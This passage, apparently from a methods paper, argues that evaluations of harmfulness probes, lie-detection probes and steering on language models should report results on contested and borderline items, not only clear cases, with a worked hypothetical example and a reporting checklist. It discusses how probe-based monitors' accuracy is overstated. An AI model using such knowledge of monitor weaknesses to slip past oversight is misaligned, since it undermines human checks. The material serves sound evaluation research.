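| The model's response varies | The rate over repeated samples | Steering effect by baseline probability |

Contested items are the easiest to mishandle because a doubtful label and a difference of opinion look the same in a table of votes. Additional expert labels can settle a doubtful diagnosis but not a difference of opinion. When opinions differ, researchers should publish a result for each defensible labelling. In the role-play test of von Klinski and colleagues, for example, the definition of a lie determined whether a probe scored above or below chance, so readers who define lying differently need to see the result under their own definition.

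### From a filtered headline to a full report

Suppose a team collects 1,000 requests to test a harmfulness probe and rates each from 1 to 10. It keeps 300 clearly harmful and 300 clearly harmless requests and drops the 400 in between. The probe flags 285 of the harmful requests and 15 of the harmless ones, so the team reports 95% accuracy.

For the full report, the team asks five people to label each of the 400 dropped requests. At least four of them agree that 150 are harmful, and at least four agree that another 150 are harmless. They split three to two on the remaining 100. The team runs the probe on all 400 at the same threshold.

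| | Clearly harmful | Mildly harmful | Contested | Harmless but close | Clearly harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 300 | 150 | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Flagged | 285 | 90 | 50 | 60 | 15 |
| Share flagged | 95% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 5% |

The probe correctly classifies 750 of the 900 requests with agreed labels, or 83%. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is between 75% and 85%, depending on how one labels the contested requests. Before the team collected the new labels, the range was 57% to 97%.

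If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is 0.99 on the clear requests and 0.92 on the 900 requests. At the original threshold, the probe flags 17% of harmless requests. If the team raises the threshold to bring this back to 5%, the probe catches only 279 of the 450 harmful requests, or 62%.

The test set still isn't a fair sample of traffic, since close calls make up a third of its harmless requests. Suppose the team expects 100,000 requests to include 94,000 clearly harmless ones, 5,000 harmless close calls, 500 mildly harmful ones and 500 clearly harmful ones, leaving contested requests aside. At the original threshold, the probe would catch 775 harmful requests and raise 6,700 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 6.8%. That is well below the 17% in the test set but above the headline figure of 5%.

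| | Clear requests only | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 83% (75% to 85% with contested requests) |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Recall at 5% false alarms | 95% | 62% |
| False alarms per 100,000 requests | 4,950 | 6,700 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 16% | 10% |

The probe in this example is still useful as a first filter. But someone who planned staffing around the headline figure would hire too few reviewers and overestimate how many harmful requests reach those reviewers.

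### Cost and unreliable labels

For probes, most of this takes little work. Counting exclusions takes almost no effort, and running a probe on an extra item takes one pass through the model. Labelling takes the most work. Five votes on each of the 400 dropped requests come to 2,000 judgements, but a random sample of 100 requests would need only 500 and would still narrow the limits considerably.

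Evaluating steering takes more work. With 400 prompts, and 20 unsteered and 10 steered answers to each, a person or model must grade 12,000 answers, and each additional steering strength adds 4,000. Researchers can reduce this number by sampling fewer answers to prompts at the two ends of the range, where the answers hardly vary. They can also estimate the baseline from the probability of the first token, as Arditi and colleagues did, though this won't work for a model that generates long reasoning before its answer.

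The objection about unreliable labels is stronger. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three people each judged 150 pairs of items and stated how sure they were. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 on the 109 pairs where at least one of them was unsure. A probe's score on labels like these partly measures luck. But keeping only the 41 pairs where all three were certain would have discarded almost three quarters of the data, and alpha on those pairs was still only 0.55.

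Low agreement also doesn't mean the labels are random. Leonardelli and colleagues removed annotators who did badly on tweets that experts had already labelled, but the remaining annotators still disagreed on many tweets. These included rhetorical questions, anger with no clear target and remarks that made sense only in context. A classifier trained on 900 unanimous tweets scored 0.75, and one trained on 900 tweets with three-to-two splits still scored 0.64. The researchers conclude that such tweets carry a useful signal and shouldn't be deleted or settled by coin flip.

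Noise matters less for a band than for a single item. Five votes are weak evidence about one request, but 100 requests with five votes each supply 500 votes, and random errors largely cancel out. Shared biases don't cancel, so if most raters mistake security jargon for malice, more raters from the same pool will repeat the error. In that case the team can keep the figure for clear cases as its main result, provided that it reports the other bands' figures alongside it and how well raters agreed in those bands.

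### A checklist

- State the exclusion rule, the number of items it removed at each step, and some examples.
- Run the probe on every item, including the excluded ones, and release the scores with the ratings and votes.
- Give results by band of grade, and AUROC at several widths of the excluded band.
- Where grades exist, add rank correlation and calibration.
- Put abstentions in their own row and items without an agreed label in their own column, and give accuracy with abstentions counted as errors as well as without them.
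- Set thresholds on unfiltered harmless items, then reweight to the expected traffic.
- If labels are missing, give the lowest and highest possible accuracy.
- For steering, plot the effect against a baseline from fresh unsteered samples.
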